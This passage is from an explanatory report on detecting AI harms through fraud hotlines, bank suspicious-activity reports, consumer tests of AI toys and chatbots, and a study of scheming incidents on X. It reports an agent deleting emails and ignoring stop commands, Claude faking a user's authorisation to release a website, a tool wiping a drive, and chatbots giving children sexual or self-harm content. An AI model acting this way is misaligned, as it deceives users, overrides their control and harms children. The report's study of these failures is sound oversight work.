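Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026), citing Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the 956 reports as investment fraud. The police describe them as AI reports of all kinds, with investment fraud the largest group. The article also gives an average loss of £28,188, but the AI reports average about £10,000. The article's figure is close to the 2025 average for all investment fraud, which was about £25,000 based on figures in the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*. The article also cites a survey in which 49% of British adults thought they could tell whether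 AI had altered a recording of a well-known person, though their confidence may have little to do with their ability.

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre publishes scam figures by contact method. Reports of text message scams fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, while reports of online scams that cost the victim money rose by 31.8%, according to the ACCC's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. Figures like these can help telephone companies and social media platforms see criminals moving from one channel to another within a year. They can't show a move to AI, because a text message is counted the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

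Singapore's ScamShield app and telephone helpline let people check a suspicious message, link or call before they pay. A service like this can record near misses, and sometimes the scammer's exact words, which would be more useful to an AI developer than a victim's summary written weeks later.

### What a developer could learn from the hotlines

Hotline reports rarely identify which tool the criminal used or which safeguard failed, the first things a developer would want to know. In the case of the fake grandson, the criminal might have faked the proof of the voice owner's consent that a voice-cloning company required, or might have run an open model at home with no safeguard to defeat. So few of the 22,364 complaints could establish an AI failure on their own, even where the victim was right that the criminal used AI.

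Hotlines are more informative about how methods spread, although annual totals arrive too late to help much. IC3 also issues public alerts, which come out sooner. On 5 December 2025, four months before the annual report appeared, it warned that criminals were using altered "proof-of-life" images and video in fake kidnappings. A company with an image generator could have tested that week whether its product would make such pictures. British reports may also become more timely, since the City of London Police say the average time to review a report and update the victim has fallen from 37 days to five.

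AI developers, unlike fraud hotlines, start with the criminal's user account. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI tools for romance scams and advertised Claude as its model with high emotional intelligence. A victim of one of those users would report a dating profile and some payments. IC3 would probably code the complaint as romance fraud and would have no reason to add the AI label unless the victim suspected that AI was involved.

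OpenAI could not establish the losses caused by the Cambodian scam network, whereas hotlines routinely ask victims how much they lost. Account monitoring also misses criminals who use another company's product, but their victims can still report to a hotline.

Developers may also see scams that fail. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. Someone who pastes a suspicious message into ChatGPT and deletes the original after a warning may never contact a hotline, but OpenAI could learn of a new method from the message before anyone has lost money.

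The two sets of records could sometimes be matched through shared details. If a scammer asks a chatbot to translate a message containing a wallet address or the web address of a fake trading platform, victims may later enter either one on IC3's form. A match would connect an account at the developer to real losses and show which prompts had got past the developer's filters. The privacy notice on IC3's form already allows the FBI to disclose complaint information to a private organisation when it needs that organisation's cooperation.

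## How banks detect and report suspicious activity involving AI

Banks see payments as they happen, and American law requires them to report those that look criminal to the government, even if no victim has complained. They do this by filing a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial crime unit. Financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

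### From alert to filing

Her bank's monitoring software might be the first to flag the $9,000 wire that the woman sent after hearing her grandson's voice, because she had never sent a wire before or because this one emptied her savings account. A teller who noticed that she was frightened could also refer the case.

An analyst then compares the alert with her account history and whatever the bank knows about the recipient. Most alerts go no further than this review. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks for a 2018 study and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts.

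The bank must file a SAR if the activity involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows of a crime or has reason to suspect one. The rule also covers attempted transactions, as FinCEN (2025) explains in its answers to banks' questions, so SARs can capture near misses. If the teller had talked the woman out of paying, for example, the bank might still have had to report the attempt.

A bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. These deadlines are far too long for the reports to stop a wire transfer. FinCEN runs a separate Rapid Response Program to recover stolen money, and its partners froze $182 million of the $363 million reported to the program in fiscal 2025.

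Most of a SAR consists of names, accounts, dates and amounts, but the analyst also writes a narrative. It serves the same purpose as the narrative in a consumer complaint, but its writer is a trained employee with access to the bank's records. Any information about AI would normally go in this narrative. In this case the analyst could write that the customer recognised her grandson's voice, and that the grandson later said he had never called.

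The bank may not tell the customer, or anyone else involved, that it has filed a SAR. Banks were unsure what else they could say, and regulators clarified this in September 2026. The ban covers the existence of the report but not the facts behind it, according to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). The bank can ask the woman what the payment is for, warn her about similar scams and tell her it is delaying the wire because it suspects fraud. It can also discuss the facts with third parties, so the SAR rule alone would not stop it from describing the call to a voice-cloning company, although privacy law might.

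Once the bank has filed the report, 464 federal, state and local agencies can find it with FinCEN's search tool. They include police forces, regulators and national security agencies. Neither the customer nor an AI developer can search these reports.

### The deepfake alert

FinCEN's staff also read the filings for trends. From 2023 they saw more and more SARs in which banks suspected deepfakes, meaning realistic but fake images, video or audio made with AI. In November 2024 FinCEN (2024) sent what it had learned back to the banks in an alert with nine warning signs. Among them were:

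- an identity photo that matches a face in an online gallery of AI-generated faces
- a customer who looks much older or younger than their stated date of birth
- a customer who blames technical glitches and asks to switch to another method during a live video check
- a webcam plugin, which can play a prepared video in place of a live one
- a new account with a burst of rapid transactions, or large payments to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges

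The first sign is fairly strong evidence of AI. The last would fit almost any fraudulent account, and FinCEN warns that no single sign is enough.

The alert also gave banks a search term, "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD", to put in the narrative and in a notes field near the top of the form. Before that, someone looking for these cases had to guess whether a bank had written "deepfake", "synthetic" or "AI-generated". Now one search can retrieve every report that uses the term. This required no new law or form, and it is better than anything in Consumer Sentinel, which has no AI category. It works because the compliance staff who write SARs read FinCEN's alerts. Members of the public would not know to add such a term to a complaint, though call-centre staff could add it for them.

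Like IC3's AI label, the term is used only when someone suspects AI, and it doesn't identify the AI tool. It also covers very different crimes, from those using a forged driving licence to those using a cloned voice.

### What the filings have shown since

The most informative public findings are in the alert itself. Criminals had opened accounts with identity documents that banks suspected were AI-generated, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds, including check fraud, loan fraud and scams in which victims sent the money themselves. An account opened with a forged document at one bank can therefore be used to receive money that a customer of another bank was tricked into sending.

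FinCEN does not appear to have published a count of deepfake reports since. The Treasury Department's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) largely repeats the alert in its discussion of AI, and the figure it cites is IC3's count of AI-related complaints. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of FinCEN's work from July to September 2026, lists fraud alerts and analyses on student aid, cryptocurrency scams and health care, but none on deepfakes. Banks are presumably still using the term, since FinCEN (2026) referred them to the alert in February for instructions on reporting romance-based investment scams.

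FinCEN has been slow with other subjects too, as the table shows.

| Subject | Notice to banks | Published analysis | Reports analysed | Suspicious activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial exploitation of older people | June 2022 | April 2024 | Over 155,000 in one year | More than $27 billion |
| Cryptocurrency investment scams | September 2023 | September 2026 | 33,904 in 28 months | About $12.7 billion |
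| Deepfakes | November 2024 | None found | Unknown | Unknown |

At that pace, a deepfake analysis could still appear in 2027. Investigators may have made good use of the tagged reports, but developers have learned nothing new from them in two years about which safeguards are failing.

About 1,300 institutions filed the reports in the cryptocurrency analysis, and each usually saw only one phase of a scam, according to The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*. One bank might see a customer's savings leave while another sees the money arrive in a shell company's account. Only FinCEN could put the phases together. The Record describes the $12.7 billion in the analysis as stolen, but FinCEN describes it as financial activity linked to suspected scams.

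### What a bank can notice that a developer cannot

A developer may be able to see a user ask its image model for a driving licence, but it can't see the user submit the picture to a bank. The bank has the licence, the rest of the application, the location of the applicant's device and, later, all activity on the account. It also keeps the image, which is much better evidence than a victim's memory of a voice.

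According to FinCEN, banks often catch these documents late, when they recheck the paperwork used to open an account. Sometimes they recheck it only because of unusual activity, such as a customer withdrawing every deposit as soon as it arrives. Staff may then run a reverse image search, use deepfake-detection software or examine the metadata stored in the image file, which can sometimes reveal which program made the image. If it does, the bank has nearly traced the image to its source, and the developer could look for the image in its own logs. Otherwise the bank knows that someone forged a document but not whether a commercial product should have refused to make it.

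Banks are in a weaker position to detect scams that use cloned voices, because they rarely hear the call and have to judge the payment by the customer's behaviour. In a long investment scam, that can be enough. According to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them*, a bank may see a customer raising money for the scam, perhaps by liquidating a retirement account, before it can prove that the final payment is fraudulent. A fake bail call leaves much less time, and a $9,000 payment may not look unusual.

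Company payments can be harder still. FinCEN cites a CNN report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Moving money was presumably part of the worker's job, so the bank would have received instructions from someone authorized to give them. In cases like this, a bank might notice something wrong with the payment, but it has almost no way to tell that AI was involved until the victim explains what happened.

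### Disputed purchases by AI agents

Complaints about purchases by AI shopping agents provide a different kind of evidence, because the AI's behaviour may be at fault. Suppose a man asks an agent to buy one printer cartridge for under $60, and it buys five. He complains to his bank. The shop received a valid order and filled it, and the developer may have logged the purchase as a success, so the bank may be the first to learn that he wanted only one.

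Existing dispute rules don't fit the case well. They mostly distinguish between payments the customer did not authorise and purchases where the goods were faulty or never came. The man authorised the agent to buy something, and there is nothing wrong with the cartridges. Under the federal rules for debit cards and bank transfers, a customer who gives another person access to an account is generally liable if that person spends more than agreed, until the customer tells the bank to stop that person's payments. Those rules were written with relatives and colleagues in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to software.

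If many customers of one AI agent had the same problem at different shops, their banks could see a pattern that no single shop would. The banks would first need to know which payments came from agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, attempts to identify these payments by giving registered agents separate payment credentials. If an agent typed its user's card number into a website, the payment would still look like the user's own.

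There is little evidence from 2026 on how often customers dispute purchases made by AI agents. No card network, bank or regulator appears to have published a count, and the Treasury Department's discussion of AI and fraud covers criminals who use AI to deceive people, not agents that buy the wrong thing. These disputes are a promising source of early warnings about AI failures, but nobody has yet shown that they work as one.

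### Britain's reimbursement rule

How hard a bank looks for fraud depends partly on who bears the loss. In the United States, a bank must usually refund a transfer that the customer did not authorise, but not one that a scammer tricked the customer into making. The woman who paid the fake bail would probably lose her $9,000, though her bank still has other reasons to protect her, including its reputation and its duty to file SARs.

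British banks now have more to lose from cases like hers, known in Britain as authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into sending the money. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000, usually within five business days. The firm that sent the payment and the firm that received it each pay half. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, although gross negligence doesn't disqualify a vulnerable customer. The requirement doesn't cover payments sent abroad.

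Victims have recovered more of their money. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, reported that they got back 86% of the money lost in eligible cases in the rule's first three months, compared with 67% in 2023 under a voluntary code. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of cases.

The rule's effect on detection is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule was in force for less than three months of 2024, so it can't explain most of the fall unless banks prepared for it early. In the first half of 2025, the first full half-year under the rule, cases fell by 8% from a year earlier while losses rose by 12% to £257.5 million. Much of the rise in losses came from large investment scams. These figures are consistent with banks stopping more small frauds, but also with criminals choosing richer targets.

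There are still good reasons to expect some improvement. A victim who may get a refund has a strong motive to tell the bank quickly, which should raise the reporting rate. The bank that receives the money now pays half of the refund, so it has more reason to look for accounts opened with forged documents, the problem described in FinCEN's alert.

The rule gives banks much less reason to detect AI failures than to detect scams. The refund is the same whether the caller used a cloned voice or did a good impression, so neither bank needs to find out which it was. The company that made the voice-cloning tool pays nothing. Banks and AI companies will have little reason to trace a scam to a faulty safeguard unless AI companies have to share the cost of refunds or banks are paid to investigate.

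### The crying wolf problem

American banks face a different kind of pressure, which encourages compliance officers to file SARs when in doubt. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025 for breaches of the law that requires SARs and other anti-money-laundering measures. By contrast, an unnecessary report takes some staff time, and the law protects the bank from being sued for filing it.

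In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. According to FinCEN, banks came to read this as a requirement to review a customer again after every suspicious activity report, which it never was. An opinion article in American Banker argues that banks came to file repeat reports instead of deciding what to do about the customer.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how penalizing banks for missed crimes can make their reports less useful. In the model, a bank sees signs of crime that the government can't, and the government relies on the bank's reports to choose what to investigate. Without some penalty for missed crimes, the bank wouldn't bother to look for crime. But as the penalty rises, the bank reports weaker suspicions to protect itself. If it reports every transaction, the government learns nothing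 from the fact that a transaction was reported.

In an invented example, a bank has 10,000 alerts. Of these, 100 look bad and each has a 60% chance of involving a crime. Another 900 are doubtful, with a 5% chance each, and the remaining 9,000 have a 0.1% chance each. A report costs the bank $100 to prepare, so it files one whenever the chance of a crime times the expected penalty for missing it exceeds $100. The police have time to investigate 100 reports, which they pick at random.

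| Expected penalty per missed crime | Reports filed | Crimes among the reports | Crimes the police find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 105 | 10 or 11 |
| $200,000 | 10,000 | 114 | About 1 |

The heaviest penalty nearly doubles the number of crimes the bank reports, but the police find almost none of them. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, which would discourage banks from filing weak ones.

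The result depends on the assumption that police cannot tell a strong report from a weak one. They can read the narrative, so the harm from over-filing should be smaller than in the table, though it is probably still substantial. In the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 study, the typical bank heard back from law enforcement about roughly 4% of its SARs. That figure comes from an industry that wants fewer obligations, and it leaves out reports that investigators read without contacting the bank. But FinCEN's own figures also suggest low use. In fiscal 2025, about 20,000 SARs named subjects of FBI investigations in five major programs, including complex financial crime and drug trafficking. That is 0.4% of all SARs filed that year, though other agencies use them too.

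### What an archive is good for

Defenders of the system reply that a report nobody reads today may matter in three years, when someone named in it becomes a suspect. The evidence for this is fairly good. Agencies ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025, mostly through their own connected systems. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched it in 94% of their cases. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, although a low response rate may have inflated that figure.

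In the same IRS figures, 88.6% of the cases the agency's investigators opened had a filing connected with the main subject, but only 11.7% began with one. Investigators mostly use filings to look up people they already suspect. Over-filing does little harm to these searches, because an investigator with a name or account number can ignore the millions of other reports.

Detecting an AI failure early is harder than searching for a known suspect. The investigator has to notice that a hundred unconnected reports describe the same style of forged passport or the same trick for getting past a video check. Weak reports make these patterns harder to spot. A search term like the one for deepfakes helps only after someone has recognised the problem and told banks what to look for.

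Better software may weaken Takáts's argument somewhat by making it easier to sort strong reports from weak ones. FinCEN is now using "high-performance data processing" on SARs to find illicit networks, according to Mondaq. A language model could also read every narrative in a year's filings, which no human team could do. But software can't recover details that the bank never recorded, and banks usually don't record the name of the AI tool.

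The government has moved somewhat towards Takáts's view. A Treasury official promised in October 2025 to "de-prioritize low-value activity", according to FinCEN (2025). In April FinCEN (2026) proposed letting institutions concentrate on higher-risk areas. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, and it would generally reserve serious enforcement against banks with a proper program in place for "significant or systemic failures", as JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* explains. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July.

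Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the Treasury to go further and raise the reporting thresholds in line with inflation. The $5,000 threshold for SARs dates from 1996 and would now be a little over $10,000. Raising it would cut the number of reports, but it would select them by dollar amount, which is a poor guide to how much they reveal about AI. The woman's bank would no longer have to report her $9,000 wire, even if it had a recording of the cloned voice.

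## How consumer groups and independent researchers test AI products

Consumer groups and researchers can look for faults before anyone complains, whereas a fraud hotline has to wait for a victim to call and a bank has to wait for an unusual payment. They buy and try products, send chatbots scripted prompts, collect accounts from people who have been harmed, and search users' public posts.

### Buying the product

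The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, publishes an annual report on dangerous toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's first tests of toys with built-in AI chatbots. The researchers bought four, with list prices totalling $494. One, a small robot said to use ChatGPT, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested.

The researchers asked the other three toys about sex, drugs, violence, religion and dangerous household objects. They also told the toys that they wanted to stop playing, and checked the privacy features and parental controls. In brief conversations, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex and drugs or refer the user to an adult. In conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour, Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy and running OpenAI's GPT-4o, described sexual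 practices in detail and brought up others that the researchers had not mentioned. It also told them where to find knives, pills and matches.

A complaint database would probably have missed this. A five-year-old can't file a complaint, the parents may be in another room, and there is no injury to report until a child acts on the advice. The testers also had the bear's exact words, and they knew which model had produced them because FoloToy lets owners choose one. When they switched to a model from the French company Mistral, Kumma explained step by step how to strike a match. The models in the other toys were harder to identify. Curio, which makes a talking rocket, names OpenAI and Perplexity only in its fine print, as companies that may receive a child's data, and the researchers could not establish which model ran the Miko 3 robot. Even someone who owns the product may therefore be unable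 to attribute a fault to a model.

False alarms arise mainly because adults ask things that children wouldn't. The researchers introduced the word "kink" themselves and concede that a child is unlikely to do so. The toys also gave different answers to the same question, and the report presents a sample of answers without counting the good and bad ones. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, did report that 27% of outputs in its own toy tests were inappropriate for children, but that percentage depends just as much on what the testers chose to ask. The Kumma result is hard to dismiss on these grounds, because the bear itself suggested role play between teachers and students.

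Before publication, OpenAI referred PIRG to its usage policies, which require companies using its models to keep minors safe, and said it monitored its services for violations. It suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. OpenAI's monitoring had evidently not led it to act sooner, perhaps because few real children had steered the bear into such conversations and the logs contained little to find.

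Kumma was back on sale by December 2025 and no longer explained how to light matches. That month, PIRG reported similar problems with a plastic rabbit made by Alilo, and the company promised a "rigorous and detailed" review. PIRG retested both toys along with five others in 2026, as Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, but the rabbit again gave sexually explicit answers.

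On November 23, 2026, more than 150 organizations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. According to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), Amazon had removed many of them by early December and now requires brands to get approval before selling them. Campaigners noted that a few were still on Amazon and that eBay had not taken similar action. Miko, whose robot did comparatively well, quoted PIRG's findings in its own defence. PIRG has no legal power over any of these companies, but its tests had an effect because OpenAI could end a toymaker's access to its models and Amazon could stop selling the toys.

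### Running scripted prompts

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question 5% of the time, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing the fault, while one who asks 60 times has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. In a scripted audit, testers write the prompts in advance, send them from test accounts and count the bad answers.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has used this method on ChatGPT with accounts that pose as children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises the group's November 2026 test of safeguards that OpenAI had promised, though it calls the group the Center for Countering Digital *Harm*. The group judged 41% of the responses harmful, and 82% when its testers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" letter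 for a simulated 13-year-old and recommended drugs that induce vomiting. It almost always failed to notify parents when a child appeared to be in crisis.

The failure to notify parents is the most useful of these findings. Complaints are unlikely to reveal it, since a parent who never gets an alert has no reason to complain. It is also easy to score, because an alert either arrives or doesn't. Common Sense Media found much the same thing when it tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. It reported in October that most of the product's safeguards failed. According to *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026), the chatbot did not alert parents when users talked about self-harm and suicide.

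The 41% figure is the share of bad answers to prompts that a campaign group chose, so the share in children's ordinary conversations could be far lower. Newsroom America's summary gives neither the number of prompts nor the grading rules. Grading can be contentious because a list of poisonous household products is dangerous to give a suicidal teenager but useful to a babysitter clearing out a cupboard. Results from test accounts may also differ from those from real ones. If an alert system looks for warning signs over several weeks, it will have little data on an account opened that morning.

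The summary includes no reply from OpenAI, but Murray and colleagues quote an August 2025 statement in which the company acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". That is a good reason for scripts to include long conversations, though they take much more work to run and grade than single questions.

A scripted audit would suit the case of the man on lithium. A tester could write 20 versions of his question about side effects and ask each of ten wellness apps every version 20 times. The 4,000 answers would show whether the advice to stop taking the drug was rare or common, and whether several apps gave it, perhaps because they ran on the same model. But someone would first have to think of asking about lithium, and that idea would most likely come from a person who has already had the problem.

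### Collecting cases from the people affected

Support groups hear from such people because they offer help. The Human Line Project, for example, gathers accounts from people who have suffered psychological harm while using chatbots, and from their families. If the Utah mother who complained to the FTC about her son joined a support group, it could ask follow-up questions, tell her to save the conversation before anyone deletes it, and find out months later how her son is doing. The FTC's form can't do any of these things. Support groups can also hear from people who are embarrassed, or who don't think of what happened to them as a consumer problem.

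A group of affected users can show that a number of people had a similar problem, but it has trouble showing how common the problem is or what caused it. People join because things went badly for them. Members also read one another's stories and may start to describe their own experiences in the same terms, which makes separate accounts look more alike than they were.

The users of some products are also unusually likely to be ill already. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, draws together lawsuits, surveys and studies about AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. According to a Harvard case study it cites, internal research at the companion app Replika found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma or the loss of a job. Such an app would accumulate distressing stories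 even if it never harmed anyone. So would any product as widely used as ChatGPT, because some of its users will be having breakdowns that it did nothing to cause.

The users who benefited are missing too. Claypool mentions a survey of 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% of whom credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. That is only about 30 people, but none of them would have had a reason to contact a support group. Larger studies don't necessarily settle the matter. In a four-week OpenAI and MIT study of nearly 1,000 people, those who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. Claypool takes this as evidence that chatbots can worsen loneliness, but it could also mean that lonely people use chatbots more.

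Companies have heard from their vulnerable users in other ways. Replika's executives considered turning the app into a mental health product but decided against it. The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, cited the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers after users attached to the model protested. A developer that responds to its loudest users could therefore keep a product that other users' families want changed.

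### Searching public posts

Many people who catch an AI system misbehaving post a screenshot instead of complaining to anyone in particular. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers did not intend. Their study, *Scheming in the wild*, from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrows about 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents in four steps.

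1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts. Each had to mention AI, include either a word associated with scheming ("lie", "bypass", "delete") or an alarmed reaction ("wtf"), and contain an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420. The study's abstract calls these "transcripts", but they are posts that might contain evidence of scheming, and most turned out not to.
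3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which scheming, or something related to it, is a likelier explanation than an ordinary error. Only 895 posts reached 5.
4. Software and a further review merged posts about the same event. One incident, in which an AI agent deleted a user's emails and ignored commands to stop, accounted for 112 posts.

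The label "scheming-related" covers AI systems that openly disobey their users as well as those that conceal what they are doing. In one incident, Claude wrote itself a message authorising the release of a website, released it, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. In another, a Google coding tool that was supposed to clear a cache wiped an entire drive, including years of photographs. The second incident looks more like a mistake than scheming, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that incompetence may explain many of the more harmful cases. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

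Few of these would reach a consumer agency, because a programmer who loses a database is more likely to warn other programmers than to complain to the FTC. News-based catalogues also miss most of them, and the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the 698. Occasionally, a complaint to an agency and a post on X describe very similar faults. The Pennsylvania user told the FTC that ChatGPT had falsely promised help from human staff, and a user on X reported that Grok had for months invented ticket numbers, review queues and contacts with human teams. An investigator who saw both reports might test other chatbots for the same kind of fault.

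Posts can mislead because people fake screenshots, exaggerate and leave out the prompt that provoked an answer. The scoring instructions penalise jokes, promotions and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They also exclude users who seem paranoid or conspiratorial. This exclusion is sensible in a study of scheming, but it would rule out complaints like the North Carolina user's about a "soulprint".

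To check Claude's scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is reassuring, though the sample is small and the researchers picked Claude because it did best of nine models on those same posts.

The study doesn't include replies from the companies. It mentions an earlier case in which a user of the coding tool Replit reported on X that the tool had wiped a database, and the attention forced Replit to update its AI agent.

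### How much of the rise is real?

The study recorded 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month of the period as in the first. The table compares the study's counts with two broader ones from X.

| Posts or incidents | 12 Oct–12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb–12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
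| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

More posting explains only part of the rise. If incidents had grown in line with the posts that passed the first screen, there would have been about 111 in the last month, 208 fewer than there were.

Greater use of agents could explain much of the remaining rise. Several companies released new models for coding and other agent work during those months, and OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running AI agents, appeared in November. An agent with access to someone's files has many more chances to do something alarming than a chatbot that only answers questions. If people gave agents three times as much work in March as in October, that alone could account for the remaining rise, even if the agents behaved no worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot separate these possibilities because they don't know how many interactions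 took place without incident.

Looser labels are a less likely explanation, since the same model applied the same rules to every post. But the evidence in the posts may have improved. So many incidents scored exactly at the threshold that a modest change in how people post, such as including the whole exchange instead of half of it, could raise many posts from a 4 to a 5. Publicity may have encouraged this. The incident that scored 8, in which an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, happened in February and drew wide attention. Merging duplicates stops a famous case from being counted many times, but it can't correct for people who read about the case and then post about their own incidents.

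The study also merges posts into incidents imperfectly. It counts five posts about Replit as five incidents, although by its own descriptions two of them repeat earlier reports and a third rounds up several companies' failures. Those posts date from October to January, so correcting the count would not reduce the figure for the last month.

The rise in well-documented public reports of scheming is too large to be chance. It is good evidence that people were encountering scheming more often, but only weak evidence that any given model had become more likely to scheme.

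### Money, access and moving targets

Testing AI toys costs more in staff time than in toys. PIRG tested seven in 2026, while the coalition that wrote to Amazon found more than 50 on Amazon's American site alone. A fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, paid for the prototype behind the X study, and such a project can stop when its grant ends. Groups that rely on donations also have a motive to lead with their most alarming results, while companies have a motive to lead with reassuring ones. Miko told Newsweek that its robot beats leading general-purpose models on child safety, but it cited its own benchmarks.

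Terms of service are another obstacle. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, so a tester who opens an account as a ten-year-old gives an age the rules don't allow. Trying to bypass a safeguard can also breach a company's terms. A developer that objects to a test may be able to close the account, which matters most to researchers who need the same account for weeks.

Testers also lack the developer's logs. PIRG could show that Kumma was capable of an hour-long conversation about sex, but only FoloToy or its suppliers could have checked whether any child had had one. For the same reason, outside testers can't tell a developer how urgent a fault is, but they can provide details to search for, such as the wording of a prompt and the time of the conversation.

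The product may also change soon after the test. Kumma's original results were out of date within about a month, and a toymaker can switch models without any change visible to shoppers. Testers therefore need to record the date and, where they can, the model version. They also need to retest, as PIRG did with the Alilo rabbit, because a company can block the prompts in a published report without fixing the underlying fault. Publishing every prompt lets other researchers check the work, but it also lets the company prepare for next year's test, so it makes sense to withhold some.

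## How separate reports become a statistical signal

A tester can ask a chatbot the same question 60 times and count the bad answers, but an agency that receives three similar complaints about a chatbot has to work out whether three is a lot. If it is, the complaints may be a signal, a pattern in reports that is unlikely to be due to chance. A signal justifies an investigation but doesn't prove what caused the harm.

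### How many complaints to expect

The number of reports an agency should expect is the product of three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the number of people, conversations or transactions that harm could have affected in a period. The harm rate is the share that were affected, and the reporting rate is the share of harmed people who report the harm to a given body.

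Suppose that the lithium patient's wellness app has one million users, that its chatbot harms one user in 10,000 each year, and that 2% of those harmed complain to the FTC. The chatbot then harms 100 people a year, and the FTC should expect two complaints. If people complain independently of one another, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of exactly *k* complaints is e⁻² × 2ᵏ / *k*!, or 13.5% for none, 27.1% for one and 27.1% for two. The chance of three or more is therefore 32%, so an agency that opened a file at the third complaint would probably miss this app.

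The table shows what happens when one of the three quantities changes.

| Users | Harm rate | Reporting rate | Expected complaints | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 2 | 32% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 20 | Almost certain |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 20 | Almost certain |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 20 | Almost certain |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.1% |

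Twenty complaints could therefore mean that an app is popular, that it is dangerous or that its users complain a lot.

Changes are also harder to detect when complaints are few. Suppose an update makes the chatbot twice as harmful, which raises the expected number of complaints about the small app from two to four a year. An agency that investigates after six complaints in a year would have a false alarm in about 1.7% of years before the update, but only a 21% chance of reaching six in the year after it. With ten million users, the expected number rises from 20 to 40. A threshold of 31 would then detect the change more than 90% of the time, with slightly fewer false alarms. Complaints are therefore much more useful for monitoring ChatGPT than for monitoring a small app that runs on the same model.

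An agency watching 1,000 small apps would also get about 17 false alarms a year at the six-complaint threshold, even if none of the apps changed. The true number would probably be higher, because complaints aren't fully independent. Members of a support group may all write to the FTC in the same week, or one angry customer may file three times.

### A method from drug safety

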